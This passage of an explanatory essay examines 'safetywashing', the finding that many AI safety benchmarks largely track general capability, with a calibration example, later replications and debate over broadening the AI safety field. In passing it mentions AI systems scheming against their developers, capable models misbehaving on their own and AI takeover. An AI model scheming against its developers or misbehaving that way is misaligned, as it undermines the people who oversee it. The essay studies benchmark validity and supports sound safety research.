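About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. Results for adversarial robustness were mixed. Among image classifiers, success on naturally confusing photographs correlated at 97.9 percent with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered images correlated at −41.8 percent. A lab could describe either kind of work as both robustness and safety. Hendrycks had helped create two of the benchmarks that tracked capability, ETHICS and the collection of confusing photographs.

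Calibration is a good example of how a metric can mix safety with capability. For a language model, it means being right 70 percent of the time when 70 percent sure. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always states the same confidence c, and is right a share a of the time. Its Brier score, a common metric on which lower is better, is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. The second part shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Model A is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Model B is 95 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, so it is overconfident, but it scores 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. Lower scores are better, so model B does better despite its worse calibration, because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 percent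 correlation with accuracy, against 20.1 percent for a metric that keeps only the calibration part. A company that announced model B's score as a safety improvement would be safetywashing, even if unintentionally.

### How far the results can be trusted

A benchmark can track capability and still measure something that matters for safety. A model that understands medicine better, for example, may well give less dangerous advice. Ren and colleagues accept this, but think safety researchers should leave such problems to people who are improving models anyway, and work on those that will persist as models improve. That advice depends on the correlations between benchmark scores and capability lasting. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper, concedes that they may not, since TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to capability among weaker models. One reader also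 pointed out that a correlation can be high even when models' scores hardly differ, which would leave little improvement to advertise.

A strongly negative correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can produce weapon designs that GPT-2 cannot. WMDP gives better safety scores to models that know less about dangerous subjects, so capable models were bound to do badly on it.

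Ren and colleagues also left out transparency, anomaly detection and backdoors, which had no well-established benchmarks. Interpretability was the largest topic in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers, so "about half" applies to the benchmarks tested, not to all safety research.

The number of models tested can also affect the correlation between benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents. Among seven models, those that did well on one safety benchmark tended to do badly on another, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is better, but several came from the same families.

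The choice of metric can change the answer too. Wang and colleagues studied R-Judge, in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and decides which are unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge scores and scores on a test of general knowledge was +0.71 when the R-Judge score averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only +0.16 when it counted just the safe records correctly identified. R-Judge's headline metric has a worse fault, because a program that called every record unsafe would have outscored five of the 21 models.

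The closest thing to a recent replication is a much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Results on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks for the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative, so more capable models did worse. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

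Desai and colleagues examined BBQ, a popular test of bias. A typical question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The text doesn't contain the answer, but a model may pick one of them out of prejudice or poor reasoning. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 76.8 percent for the BBQ questions whose answer is in the text. BBQ includes those questions only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind had reported the results as a safety metric.

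This supports only part of the dilution charge, because a benchmark can be independent of capability and still have nothing to do with catastrophe. Bias tests mostly did well by Ren and colleagues' standard, but fairer loan decisions won't keep a superintelligent system under control. The published research is better evidence. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, only 28 were mainly about the topics closest to catastrophic risk.

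### Does it matter why people do the work?

One answer to the dilution charge is that a defence against jailbreaks works equally well whether its inventor was motivated by fear of extinction or by career ambition. Research done for other reasons may even be more useful than research done out of fear. Hendrycks based a recruitment strategy on this idea, and in the Alignment Newsletter he said he expected a larger field to make safety methods cheaper and more widely adopted.

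Carlini argues more broadly that, for now, progress against any form of harm helps with the others. He would like to recruit people who currently make models more capable. He isn't trying to move researchers from present harms to future ones, since they would lose much of their skill by switching subjects.

The reply is that motives affect which problems people choose. An academic who needs a publication will prefer a problem with an accepted benchmark, and few such benchmarks exist for AI systems that scheme against their developers. Standards can also slip when nobody cares about the original purpose of the research. Ren and colleagues recall that early researchers studying corrupted images used metrics that controlled for general ability, but later researchers drifted away from such metrics.

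Asking researchers to state a motive probably won't fix this, because with a little ingenuity they can connect almost any AI paper to existential risk. The 2022 ML Safety workshop offered prizes that encouraged authors to make this connection.

Having the right motive doesn't guarantee that researchers choose the right problem, though. Research on overseeing superhuman AI appealed mainly to people already worried about advanced AI. Scores on both of its benchmarks closely tracked capability, while scores on jailbreak tests, which robustness researchers readily took up, did not. In the oversight researchers' defence, they use GPQA to test whether a less knowledgeable supervisor can get correct answers out of a model, and comparing different models' raw scores doesn't measure that.

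Carlini's choices suggest that motive matters a good deal in what researchers work on, but that their skills limit their options. Worry about larger risks led him to change about half of his research. Yet in 2025 he wrote that he didn't know how to do effective research on misalignment, and his new projects still drew on his experience with attacks. He may have since found a way to do it, because MATS's *Nicholas Carlini*, his mentor profile on the training programme's website, lists control, scheming and deception among his topics.

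### What a broad label gains and loses

A broad label makes the field bigger. Carlini skimmed the papers at the 2025 COLM conference and thought about 10 percent were close to safety, or about 20 percent if he was very generous. A broad label probably also makes the field more respectable, since a computer science department may happily hire somebody in "AI safety" when the term covers robustness and privacy, but hesitate over a specialist in AI takeover. The most concrete gain is shared tools, such as adversarial attacks and probes.

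People with different worries about AI can also gain politically by working together. Carlini compares AI to a coal power station, where the neighbours object to the soot and people far away object to climate change, but both want less coal burned. He admits the alliance could break down. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might want every computer chip to report its calculations to the government, while others would see that as a disastrous loss of privacy.

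The worst harm is false assurance. A hospital manager who reads that a new model has a higher safety score may assume it is less dangerous. But if the score mostly reflects capability, the model may also be more useful to someone making a weapon. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points to preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

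A broad label can also dilute priorities. Some fairness researchers worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, while people worried about catastrophe fear that work on present harms distracts from it. A funder who sees hundreds of new safety papers may conclude that loss of control is getting plenty of attention. According to the forum post about *Safetywashing*, if AI systems take over much of AI research, safety teams may have little computing power and could waste it on raising scores that would have risen anyway.

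These drawbacks are real, but most come from vague claims of progress, not from the breadth of the field. A university group can call itself an AI safety lab without misleading anyone if its papers state which harm they address. Ren and colleagues want everyone who proposes a safety benchmark to report how closely it tracks general capability. This has become easier because Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers and scores, and a researcher can run a new benchmark on some of the same models at fairly low cost.
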